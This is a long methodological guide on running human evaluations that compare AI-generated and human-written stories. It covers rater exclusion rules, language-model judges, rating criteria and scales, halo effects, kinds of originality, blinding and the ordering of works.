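Attention checks can catch raters who don't read the works. A team can ask a simple question about the plot, record how long each rating takes, or show one story twice. Repeating a story also helps to separate a careful rater's taste from chance variation in their scores.

Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. This cutoff was very lenient, since reading two 450-word excerpts in that time would take 1,800 words a minute. Someone who skimmed both in a minute would have passed. The written explanations were a stronger check because the researchers could look for reasons that were generic, off-topic or inconsistent with the choice.

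Their AI detector helped catch raters who pasted in a chatbot's answer, but no detector can catch someone who asks a chatbot which story is better and then gives its reasons in their own words. A study with many such raters would partly measure a chatbot's judgments but report them as human. Supervised sessions avoid this and are practical for a panel of five.

Every check needs a rule for what happens to those who fail it. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 workers, or 18.6%, for explanations that they had copied from the task, that did not match their answers or that were too vague to interpret. With so many exclusions, the rule can influence the result. In a panel of five, a single exclusion can decide it:

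| Raters kept | Generated stories | Human-made stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.40 | 3.50 | −0.10 |
| Without rater E | 3.35 | 3.35 | 0.00 |
| Without rater A | 3.28 | 3.48 | −0.20 |

Dropping rater E as "too harsh on the generated stories" would give the human and generated stories equal scores, while dropping rater A would double the human stories' lead. Researchers who choose raters after seeing the scores can find an innocent reason for either decision, and may sincerely believe it.

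Researchers have to write down the rules for excluding raters before the first score arrives, ideally in a preregistration, a plan filed publicly in advance. The rules should be based on conduct, such as a failed plot question or an impossibly short reading time, and never on which source a rater prefers. Even a rule against raters who give everything the same score needs care. One admissions officer rated nearly every essay 2 for likelihood of AI authorship, and may have been lazy or may have seen no difference between the essays. If doubts remain, the team can publish the result with and without that rater.

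### Language models as raters

An AI judge can score thousands of stories cheaply and without tiring, but it may not reach the same verdicts as the people it replaces. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test because AI and human panels scored the same works.

In one experiment, researchers asked 148 teams of three students to design a product in 40 minutes and randomly varied when each team could use an AI assistant. Some teams had it for the first 15 minutes, while they were collecting ideas, and others for the next 15, while they were choosing among their ideas and developing them. Four experts then scored every proposal for creativity without knowing which group it came from. The teams with early access scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those with late access (p = 0.019).

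Ten leading language models scored the same proposals with the same rubric. Their scores put the difference at −0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.77), effectively zero. Yet the models looked reasonably good by the usual check. Their scores for the teams had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' scores, and they agreed with the experts that having the assistant generally helped.

Part of the disagreement between the expert and model panels came from the number of proposals each team submitted. Each extra proposal was associated with a drop of 0.18 points in the experts' scores but only 0.06 in the models', and the late-access teams tended to submit more. Adjusting for this reduced the disagreement only from 0.66 to 0.55 standard deviations. Most of the disagreement arose because the models' scores did not reflect the weaker originality and fit that the experts saw in the late-access proposals.

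The experts may have been wrong. The researchers tested eight comparisons, and the strictest corrections for this raise the p-value for this one to 0.086 or 0.107. But the early-access teams stayed ahead no matter which one of the four experts the researchers left out. If the aim is to learn what experts think, a model panel that misses this difference is not an adequate substitute.

Models have also disagreed with people about which source is better, which matters even more for parity claims. Tutone and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score their 200 stories. It rated the generated stories higher on all eleven criteria and gave every one of them 5 out of 5 for creativity and originality, while the volunteers saw little difference. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, found a similar disagreement over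 drawings. Their 255 human raters put artists first, then other people, and AI images last, but GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant difference between human and AI images overall. Both of these judges are well behind current models, but the ten in the study by Huang and colleagues were leading models of 2026.

A high correlation with human scores does not rule out such a bias. A model judge could match the invented panel's average for every human-made story and score every generated story 0.4 above the panel's average. If the panel's averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each source, the judge's scores would correlate at about 0.95 with the panel's over all 60 stories. But the judge would rate the generated stories 0.3 higher on average than the human-made ones, while the panel rated them 0.1 lower.

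Researchers who want to use a model judge should therefore check its source gap against that of a human panel on the same works. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* includes such a check for GPT and Claude models. The AI judge scored GPT outputs 0.33 points higher than the human raters did, and Claude outputs 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that the judge was fair. GPT led Claude by 0.12 points in the human scores and by 0.29 in the judge's.

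If a model judge replaces the panel, the team must again decide whose opinion to measure. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) examines what disagreement among experts means for the design of automatic judges. In the invented study, a judge tuned to the average of the editors' and readers' scores would reproduce an opinion that neither group holds. The team could instead tune a separate judge to each group, but it would need scores from real editors and readers. A model judge can then score stories beyond those the panel rated, provided that the panel has rated enough stories from both sources to show that the gap between sources in the judge's scores matches the gap in its own.

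## Choosing the criteria and the scale

The team in the invented study wants to measure the originality of its stories, so it has to turn that criterion into a question for its raters. The wording will affect the answers. A rater could answer the similar questions "How original is this story?" and "How much did this story surprise you?" differently, because a sudden death in the last line can surprise someone who has read the same plot a dozen times.

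### From a criterion to a question

A single overall question is quick to answer, but it can hide that a text is strong in one quality and weak in another. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, gave 58 readers with backgrounds in creative writing the first halves of 25 Japanese stories, each with four possible endings to rank from best to worst. The story's author had written one ending, ChatGPT had written two, and the author and ChatGPT had written the fourth together. The joint endings ranked slightly higher than the others. In focus groups two weeks later, participants described them as polished and safe, and some said they lacked originality, which a ranking for overall quality can't show. But the focus groups had only seven members and nobody had scored originality, so it would take another study to establish whether the joint endings were less original.

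Asking about several criteria reveals such trade-offs. The chess experts, for example, scored the booklet puzzles clearly higher than the book puzzles on fun but hardly higher on creativity. However, a team with five criteria has five chances to find one on which its model looks equal to people, so it should name its main criterion before collecting any scores.

The team must also decide whether to define a criterion such as originality. If it doesn't, one rater may take originality to mean an unusual plot and another an unusual style, and the average of their scores will measure neither. A definition will probably make the scores agree better, but they will reflect the team's view of originality. If the team defines it as an unusual plot, a story that tells a familiar plot in startling sentences will score badly.

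Raters also need to know what the numbers mean. The team can describe the points in words. A 1 might mean "I have read this story many times", a 3 "familiar, with some fresh turns" and a 5 "I have read nothing like it". It can also supply anchor examples, which are sample stories that it has already labelled 1, 3 or 5. Examples are more concrete than descriptions, but raters may follow them too closely. If the sample for 5 is a story told in letters, raters will probably give other stories with unusual formats higher scores because they resemble it.

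### Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists who study creativity have a well-known argument for leaving the criterion undefined. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts in a field rate a set of works for creativity using their own sense of the word. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, defend it by pointing out that Nobel Prize committees ask experts rather than award points from a checklist.

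*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) summarises the technique's rules. Judges need experience in the field. They work alone, without training or specific guidance, and each sees the works in a different random order. They rate the works only against each other, not against the best the field has produced. Researchers using the technique on a new kind of task should also have the judges rate other qualities, such as technical execution, to check that the creativity scores measure something separate.

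Judges often agree well. In 21 studies of collages, poems and stories, Amabile reported reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.93. Those figures describe the average of a whole panel, so they rise as researchers add judges. In a study of more than 200 poems that Cseh and Jeffries describe, 106 college students reached 0.94 and ten poets 0.83, but when the researchers recalculated the students' figure for a panel of ten, it fell to 0.53. An undefined criterion works only if the raters already have similar definitions, and the poets apparently did. Novices and experts have agreed with each other more about short stories than about poems, so expertise may matter less to the invented team than to one studying poems.

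The main objection is that the technique treats expert agreement as the definition of creativity. If all the judges share a bias, such as a preference for elegant sentences, it affects the result and cannot be detected from the scores.

Comparing works only with each other can also make two groups look closer to parity when stronger works join the set. As Baer and McKool note, a poem that scores highly among pedestrian poems might score much lower among better ones. Suppose that human-made stories lead generated ones by 0.4 on a five-point scale, and the team then adds 30 stories from published collections. If the raters reserve 4 and 5 for the new stories, the original 60 have to fit between 1 and 3, which is half the previous range. The lead could shrink to 0.2 even though the stories are unchanged. Adding a stronger group of reference works is still a good idea, but the team should then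 expect smaller gaps among the rest.

### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

A rubric breaks a broad quality into specific questions. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents one for short stories. Eight writing professionals proposed 126 measures of creativity, which the researchers grouped into fourteen yes-or-no questions. They arranged the questions under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established psychological test. Ten creative writers then applied the questions to 48 stories.

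Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three models wrote the other 36. Three of the ten experts judged each story and gave a written reason for every answer. The results for the three originality questions were:

| Question | *New Yorker* | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an average reader get a unique and original idea from it? | 75% | 19% | 11% | 0% | 0.66 |
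| Is it original writing without clichés? | 92% | 44% | 19% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Is it original in form? | 64% | 8% | 0% | 3% | 0.41 |

The percentages show how often experts answered yes. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. The three models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the questions are still useful.

The rubric shows that GPT-4 did fairly well at avoiding clichés and very badly on form, a difference that a single score for originality would have obscured. A researcher can also read the experts' reasons for their ratings, whereas Amabile's judges never explain theirs.

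Even with the rubric, an expert deciding whether a story is "original in form" still needs a definition of "original". The question about clichés also combines two questions, so a rater has no correct answer for an original story that contains a cliché.

Adding up the answers can also hide a lack of originality. The experts agreed much better on the number of tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on individual tests (0.41 on average), so the researchers recommend using all fourteen together. But only three of the fourteen concern originality, so a story could fail all three and still pass eleven, close to the *New Yorker* stories' average of 11.9. The total is a reasonable measure of good short fiction, but a team making a claim about originality shouldn't use it.

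The tests are also expensive. An expert earned $80 for assessing four stories, which took two to two and a half hours. If the invented team used the full set on its 60 stories, each rater would need at least 30 hours, and all five would cost $6,000. Reading the stories takes about four hours, so most of that time would go on writing reasons. A sensible compromise is to ask one question about originality for every story and have the raters explain their scores for a few of the stories.

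### Ratings, side-by-side choices and rankings

So far the raters have given each story a score or a yes. They could also read two stories and pick the more original, or put several in order. The formats record different things:

| Format | What it records | Work for one rater with 30 stories from each source | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | The level of each story | 60 scores | A common meaning for the numbers, since severity differs |
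| Side-by-side choice | The better of two stories | 30 choices, if each story appears once | The size of the lead, and whether either story is good |
| Ranking in sets of four | The order within each set | 15 rankings | The distances between stories, and the level of the whole set |

Ratings are the natural choice if the team wants to know whether a story is good. But raters use the numbers differently, and someone who gives an early story 5 out of 5 can't score a better one higher. Researchers also disagree on the best number of points. Studies using Amabile's technique have used scales of three to ten points, usually without a stated reason. Cseh and Jeffries cite research that favours five to seven, while *Art or Artifice?* cites research in which the number made no difference to reliability. The invented team's five-point scale is a safe choice.

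Side-by-side choices remove differences in rater severity, because a harsh rater and a generous one can pick the same story. They also discard how much better the chosen story was. Suppose a rater compares five pairs and would score the generated stories 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the human-made ones 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5. The generated stories win four of the five pairs, but both sets average 2.6, and the only excellent story is human-made. A publisher looking for one outstanding story might prefer the human-made set, while a website that needs reliable filler might prefer the generated one.

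A graded choice recovers some of the lost information. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), raters could call either story "clearly better" or "slightly better", or call a tie. Only one person judged each of the 30 pairs, so the study cannot show whether raters agree more on such choices than on scores.

Rankings make good use of reading time. Ranking four stories gives six pairwise comparisons, and Asano and Bastos's readers needed only one to two and a half hours to rank 100 short endings. But nobody can reliably rank sixty stories in one list, so researchers have to divide them into sets.

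Researchers often turn ranks into points, which makes the results look more informative than they are. Asano and Bastos awarded 10, 7, 4 and 1 points for the four places, as if the gap between best and second best were always the same as that between third and worst. The joint endings averaged a total of 145.0 points over the 25 stories, the original human endings 139.6, and the two kinds of ChatGPT ending 134.6 and 130.7. The difference between the highest and lowest totals is equivalent to less than a fifth of a place per story.

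Their four totals average 137.5, as any panel's would, because every set of four contains 22 points. A reader who loved all the endings would produce the same average as one who hated them all. Rankings can therefore show that two sources are close but not that either is good. The same is true of scores when raters must use each point on the scale equally often, as some versions of Amabile's technique require.

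### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality raises a rater's scores for others. It is a particular risk with generated text, which is usually fluent. A rater who enjoys the smooth sentences may also give higher scores for plot, characters and originality. Untrained readers may be the most prone to it, since the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's report mostly explained their preferences by flow and clarity.

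A small halo effect could produce the invented study's result. Suppose the generated stories score 0.7 points higher on fluency than the human-made ones, and each extra point of fluency adds 0.3 to a rater's originality score. Fluency then adds 0.21 to the model's average originality score. Without it, the model would have scored about 3.2 instead of 3.4, and the human writers would have led by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

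It is hard to establish how large the effect is in practice. Amabile's studies of collages suggest that experts can judge creativity separately from polish. According to Baer and McKool, the judges' creativity scores correlated at only 0.13 with their scores for technical goodness and at −0.26 with neatness. The correlation with aesthetic appeal was higher, at 0.43, which could be a halo effect or could mean that creative collages really are more attractive. Polish is harder to ignore in stories than in collages, because a reader has to get through the prose to reach the plot.

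In *Art or Artifice?*, experts' overall opinion of a story may have influenced their answers on individual criteria. The three models wrote their stories from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots, so each *New Yorker* story shared its plot with three model stories. Yet experts found a unique and original idea in 75% of their readings of the *New Yorker* stories and in no more than 19% for any model. The ideas may have been in how the writers developed the plots. But experts may also have given stories they admired credit for everything, which would also fit the *New Yorker* stories' lead on all fourteen tests. The procedure could have encouraged this, because each expert answered all fourteen questions about one story before reading the next.

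Telling raters to ignore polish may help them agree. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with Caveats*, had 16 professional graphic designers rate 30 typographic designs and 30 image-based ones for creativity. On each task, eight of them received standard instructions. The other eight also read a sentence asking them to judge only creativity, even though it probably overlaps with qualities such as technical execution. These eight agreed more closely, at 0.82 against 0.73 for the typographic designs and 0.80 against 0.75 for the images. With eight designers in each group, differences of this size could be chance, but the extra sentence is easy to add.

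The invented team could also have the raters score fluency and check whether the stories that gain on fluency also gain on originality. If they do, the team can't be sure that a halo is the cause, because a talented writer may be both fluent and original. Using separate panels for fluency and originality prevents a rater from making the two scores match, though smooth prose may still influence the originality panel.

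The most direct way to test whether fluency affects originality ratings is to change only the fluency. An editor could tidy the sentences of some human-written stories without changing the plots, and different raters could score the original and edited versions. If the edited stories scored higher, the raters would be rewarding polish.

### Three meanings of originality

Even without a halo effect, a score for originality can be hard to interpret, because "original" can mean that a story surprises its reader (surprise), differs from existing stories (novelty), or differs from the same model's other stories (variety). A blind score for each work measures surprise, but gives little evidence of novelty and almost none of variety.

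Surprise depends on the rater as much as on the story. A twist that delights someone who rarely reads crime fiction may bore a fan of the genre, and neither is wrong. Raters can therefore disagree widely, as they did in a study by Singh and colleagues, which mainly tested whether models write worse stories when they receive their instructions a piece at a time. Three volunteers scored 100 of the stories from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.232 for craft and only 0.036 for originality. On originality, their scores matched exactly about 30% of the time and differed by just over a point on average.

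These figures are Krippendorff's alphas, which describe the agreement between single raters, so they can't be compared with Amabile's 0.72 to 0.93, which describe the reliability of a panel's average. But 0.036 is very low even for single raters. With so little agreement, the scores are mostly noise, so two sources could easily get similar averages.

Raters might agree more about originality if the stories varied more. All the stories came from six fairly small models, and the tasks fixed much of each plot in advance. One task required a blacksmith who fears fire, has secretly sabotaged his own army's swords, and faces the general at the end. Stories written to such a brief probably don't differ much in originality, so raters have little to agree on. In *Art or Artifice?*, where the stories ranged from GPT-3.5's to those of celebrated authors, experts agreed better on the originality questions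 (0.40 to 0.66) than on most of the fluency questions (0.27 to 0.48).

**Novelty** depends on what has already been written, so raters can judge it only as far as they know the field. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) showed how much experts can miss. In an earlier study led by Chenglei Si, experts scored a shuffled mix of human and AI-generated research proposals and rated the AI ones as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi used Si's method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate 36 proposals, then added four of Si's published examples and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers automatically. They told 13 experts to assume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

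In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, a 4 that it combined large parts of two or three, and a 1 that it was completely novel. Because a 4 or 5 refers to particular papers, Gupta and Pruthi could email those papers' authors and ask whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including the cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%.

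One of Si's four examples described the same method as an existing paper in new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Si's expert reviewers did not notice the match. Their novelty scores reflected how new the proposal seemed to them.

The 24% can't be compared with a human rate, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't check any human-written proposals, and human researchers also reinvent things. Telling experts to presume plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by at least two points. Neither problem affects Si's example, where blind novelty scoring failed to detect a copy.

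To show that generated stories are as novel as human-made ones, a study therefore needs a search for sources as well as a score. The hypothetical team could give experts an hour with each story, generated or human-made, to name the closest existing work and rate the resemblance. Fiction is harder to check than research because borrowing a plot is often legitimate, so the rubric would have to distinguish a shared premise from a copied sequence of events.

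The scores don't measure **variety** because raters judged each story separately. If the model had written the same story 30 times, and each copy had received an average of 3.4 from raters who saw no other copy, the model's average would be 3.4, the same as for 30 very different stories of that standard. In Appel and colleagues' study, each reader saw only one story, so nobody could have noticed repetition across stories.

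Raters who read all 60 stories may notice repetition, but then a story's score depends on its place in the sequence. The first story about a lighthouse keeper might get a 4 and the fifth a 2. Repetition would lower the model's average somewhat, but the team couldn't tell from that average how repetitive the model is.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) measured variety directly. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from the prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often the plot jumps in time. The answers place each story in an abstract space where similar stories are close together.

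The AI stories clustered in one region, while the human stories occupied a different one and were more spread out. On average, a human story was 22% further from the centre of the human group than an AI story was from the centre of its own model's group. The narrator spelled out the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. A rater who read only one of the AI stories would find a clear plot with a tidy moral and might give it a good score, because the pattern is visible only across many stories.

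Russell and colleagues also measured each story's rarity by its distance from the 25 most similar stories. The average human story was at the 71st percentile and the average AI story at the 49th. This comparison probably favours the human stories, because five out of six stories in the collection came from models, so an AI story had many more potential neighbours of its own kind. The 22% difference in spread doesn't have this problem, but it may still be somewhat too large, since the researchers chose their questions by looking for features that distinguished the sources. A rare story is also not necessarily a good one, since a muddled plot can be very unusual.

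Gupta and Pruthi found a similar pattern in research proposals. Within a topic, the titles of AI-generated proposals were about a quarter less spread out than those of human-written papers.

The hypothetical team could measure variety by showing raters two stories from the same source and asking how alike they are. Thirty stories make 435 pairs, so it would need to sample perhaps 40 from each source. It should also have the model answer some prompts several times, because the team supplied the 30 prompts and the differences between them may account for much of the variety in the stories. If the generated pairs were much more alike than the human ones, the model could be a poor choice for an editor filling an anthology, even if it matched the freelancers' average for originality.

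## Hiding the source and mixing the works

The invented team has five raters to score its stories for originality. A rater's beliefs about a story's author can change the score, and so can the stories the rater has just read. The team can partly control both.

### What a label does to a score

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, keeping the text the same and changing only what they told readers about its author. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that readers gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written the text.

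The researchers tried to remove this penalty and could not. They tested poems and prose, with stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its logic and coherence. They described the AI as highly capable, or gave it a name and a gender. The penalty even applied to prize-winning stories by human writers when the researchers attributed them to AI, or to a person using AI as a tool. The best explanation they found was that readers considered the labelled texts less authentic. The participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology, and attitudes may shift as generated text becomes more common.

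Labels can also create an appearance of parity between human and generated work. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 exercises from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of the 30 exercises. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

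| What the judges saw | How often people chose GPT-4's passage | How often AI models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Blind readers slightly but significantly preferred GPT-4's passages to Queneau's. When the passages carried true labels, people's choices did not differ significantly from an even split, so a researcher who ran only that version could have concluded that readers had no preference. Because the labels named Queneau, some of the difference may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but that version used only AI models as judges. Labels shifted the models' choices more than twice as much as people's, so a team that uses an AI judge needs to hide the source from it too.

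### Removing the cues

Hiding a work's source from raters requires removing clues from the text. Models often add a sentence before the work, such as "Here is the rewritten version:", and Haverals and Martin deleted these. Human-written text can contain clues too. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) removed odd marks that earlier processing of the dataset had left in the human-written stories. They also cut all the stories, human and generated, to under 150 words, ending on a complete sentence. This hides differences in length, but raters can't judge endings that were cut.

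The hypothetical team can leave its stories whole, since none exceeds 1,000 words. It should remove bylines and dates, convert every story to plain text, and use the same font, paragraph spacing, quotation marks and dashes throughout. It should either keep all the titles or remove them all. File names should be random codes, because a rater who opens "model_14" will know that a model wrote the story. The person who deals with the raters shouldn't have the list that matches codes to sources.

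Typing errors give away the source, because people make more of them than models do. If the raters are judging originality, the team can correct the errors in both sets, since spelling doesn't affect originality. If they are judging overall quality, the errors should stay, because careless spelling is part of what is being rated. The same reasoning rules out heavier editing. If the model ends every story with a moral, cutting the morals would hide the source but also improve the stories being rated.

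The team also has to decide what to tell the raters. Raters who know that some of the stories are machine-written may look for signs of AI writing instead of judging the story. Haverals and Martin did not mention AI in the instructions or screens shown to their blind group. Chiang and Lee explained the purpose of their project to the raters only after the rating was finished, a reasonable compromise between blinding and honesty.

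### Drift, contrast and a schedule

Raters' standards can change between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two people labelled examples of the habit. One rater applied the label "annoying" to 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in a first batch and to 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The researchers also hid 80 repeated examples in the sequence. One rater gave the same label again to 61 of them, and the other to 67.

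Drift of this kind does the most damage when the sources come in separate batches. Suppose a rater becomes stricter by 0.1 points with every ten stories. If that rater reads the 30 generated stories first, the generated stories lose 0.1 points on average and the human-made stories lose 0.4. The 0.3-point gap is enough to turn the human writers' lead of 0.1 into a lead of 0.2 for the model. In a mixed sequence, both sets lose about 0.25 points, so the difference between them hardly changes.

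A score can also depend on the stories just before it, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a rater who noticed a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. If all five raters in the invented study read the stories in the same order, a story that follows a brilliant one could lose points from all of them. Their scores would agree, and the team would mistake the effect of the order for a difference in quality. Giving each rater a different order may lower their agreement slightly, but it keeps the contrast effects from falling on the same stories for every rater.

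Two stories on the same subject cause a related problem, because the second will probably seem less original. The invented team therefore matches each generated story with the human-made story closest to it in subject and numbers the pairs from 1 to 30. If both sources had written from the same prompts, each prompt would form a pair. For each rater, a program then shuffles the 30 numbers into six groups of five and fills six blocks of ten stories. Rater A's schedule might be:

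| Block | Generated stories from pairs | Human-made stories from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 11, 17, 22, 29 | 1, 7, 14, 20, 24 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 13, 25, 30 | 3, 10, 18, 23, 28 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 15, 19, 27 | 5, 12, 16, 21, 26 |
| 4 | 1, 7, 14, 20, 24 | 4, 11, 17, 22, 29 |
| 5 | 3, 10, 18, 23, 28 | 2, 8, 13, 25, 30 |
| 6 | 5, 12, 16, 21, 26 | 6, 9, 15, 19, 27 |

The two stories in a pair are always three blocks apart, with at least 20 other stories between them. The program shuffles the ten stories within each block, so Rater A might begin with human-made story 14, then read generated stories 22 and 4, then human-made story 1. Each rater reads the six blocks in separate sessions, with about 40 minutes of reading in each.

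A single shuffle of all 60 stories would be simpler, but there is about an 8% chance that a rater's first ten stories would include eight or more from the same source. Blocks also help if a rater drops out, because someone who stops after three blocks has read 15 stories from each source, and the team can still calculate a source gap. The team shouldn't tell raters that each block is evenly split, though, because a rater who has counted five machine-written stories in a block will know that the rest are human-written.

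### Separate, mixed or side by side

The best-known evidence on how to present the works comes from Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer's *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021). They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story written by a user, and trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write stories for the same prompts. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

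Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories and workers who saw only human-written stories gave similar scores. Karpinska and colleagues then recruited new workers and showed them the GPT-2 and human-written stories for the same prompt together. GPT-2's average for relevance fell from 3.44 to 2.70, and its average for likability from 3.42 to 2.99. Scores for the human-written stories changed less. The researchers suggest that workers who repeatedly read incoherent stories become more generous, and that seeing a human-written story for comparison corrects this.

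Part of the change could come from differences between the groups of workers, since nobody took part in both versions. To see how much groups vary, the researchers had new workers score the human-written stories on three different days, and the average relevance scores were 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. GPT-2's drop of 0.74 is about three times the largest gap between those averages, so the way the stories were presented probably mattered.

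In the same paper, three English teachers rated the human-written stories first and the generated ones a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. They still scored GPT-2 much lower on everything except grammar, so the paper does not show that teachers also need to see the two kinds of text together, although it is sometimes read that way. The teachers did say that having the human text alongside would have made it easier to set their scale.

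Chiang and Lee later ran a close replication, using the same forum and the same type of model. Three other teachers rated 200 generated stories and then 200 human-written ones, without a break. When reviewers asked why the stories weren't mixed, Chiang and Lee hired three more teachers and gave them all 400 in one shuffled sequence. The table shows how far the human-written stories led on average:

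| Raters and presentation | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story each, three days (Karpinska and colleagues) | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together (Karpinska and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, batches a week apart (Karpinska and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Teachers, batches without a break (Chiang and Lee) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
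| Other teachers, one mixed sequence (Chiang and Lee) | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.57 |

Mixing had no consistent effect on the teachers' ratings. The human lead shrank for coherence and likability but grew for relevance, and with three teachers in each arrangement, all of these changes could be due to differences between teachers. The evidence that presentation can reverse a result therefore comes mostly from crowd workers. It also comes from a model whose stories often strayed from their prompts within a few lines, and the differences between human writing and current models' writing are much subtler. Mixing is still the better choice because it adds no work and protects against drift.

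The teachers in the first study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale. That is one or two of the invented team's six blocks, so the team should give its raters at least ten practice stories.

A work's rating also depends on the other works in the mixture, because people tend to use the whole scale whatever they are rating. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a test in which listeners had rated recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers of very different quality. They had new listeners rate only the best half, then others the best quarter, and so on down to the best eleven, five of which were real human voices. No recording from these eleven had received a 1 out of 5 in the original test, but many did in the smallest test, where one system's average was 1.28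 points lower.

The more worrying result for parity claims is that the original test found only two statistically significant differences among the top eleven systems, while the smallest test found 25 with a broadly similar number of ratings per system. The poor systems in the original test had made the good ones look alike. Stories by an old, weak model could have the same effect in the invented team's mixture, and so could stronger stories from published collections.

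A model's average from one study can't be compared with a human average from another. Cooper and Yamagishi mention that the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Better competing systems in the later tests are one likely reason for the decline, though the listeners, sentences and training data also differed.

Studies can go beyond mixing the works and show them in pairs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) explains the reasoning, dating back to 1927, that people should be more reliable when they compare two things than when they judge each alone. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge outputs prepared at several levels of quality, either in pairs or with a rubric. The ranking from the pairs had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from the rubric. People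 picked the better output in only 67% of pairs, so the benefit came from combining many judgments.

Choosing the better of two works doesn't show whether either is good, so researchers can show the works together and still ask for a score for each, as Karpinska and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues did the same for part of their study, with the two texts in random order. Random order guards against a habit of favouring the text on the left helping one source, but it can still leave the sides unbalanced. If a coin toss decided the order of each of 30 pairs, one source or the other would be on the left at least 20 times in about one study in ten. It is safer to put each source on the left exactly 15 times and choose those pairs at random.

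Side-by-side display also makes it harder to keep raters blind. A rater who suspects that each pair contains one machine-written story can identify the source of both by recognising either one. The invented team has no shared prompts that would create natural pairs, so it is better off showing the stories one at a time in a single mixed sequence.

### Checking whether the raters could tell

Blinding can fail even if the team removes every formatting cue, because the prose itself may reveal that a model wrote the story. The simplest check is to have each rater look at the opening of every story again after the sixth block, when all the scores are in, and rate how likely it is that AI wrote it, from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI"). The team should also ask whether the rater had read the story before the study. Asking after each story would rely less on memory, but the raters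 would know what the study was about from the second story on.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers at a public policy school read essays in random order and, after each one, rated its quality and the likelihood that AI wrote it, both on six-point scales. The 100 essays were all on the same topic and came from applicants with similar backgrounds. Four officers rated all 100 and the fifth rated 60, for a total of 460 ratings.

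The officers could tell the two kinds apart fairly well. The paper reports an AUC of 0.70, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay received a higher likelihood rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The "AI" essays were those that GPTZero, a commercial detector, had identified, so the AUC measures agreement with the detector, not with known authorship.

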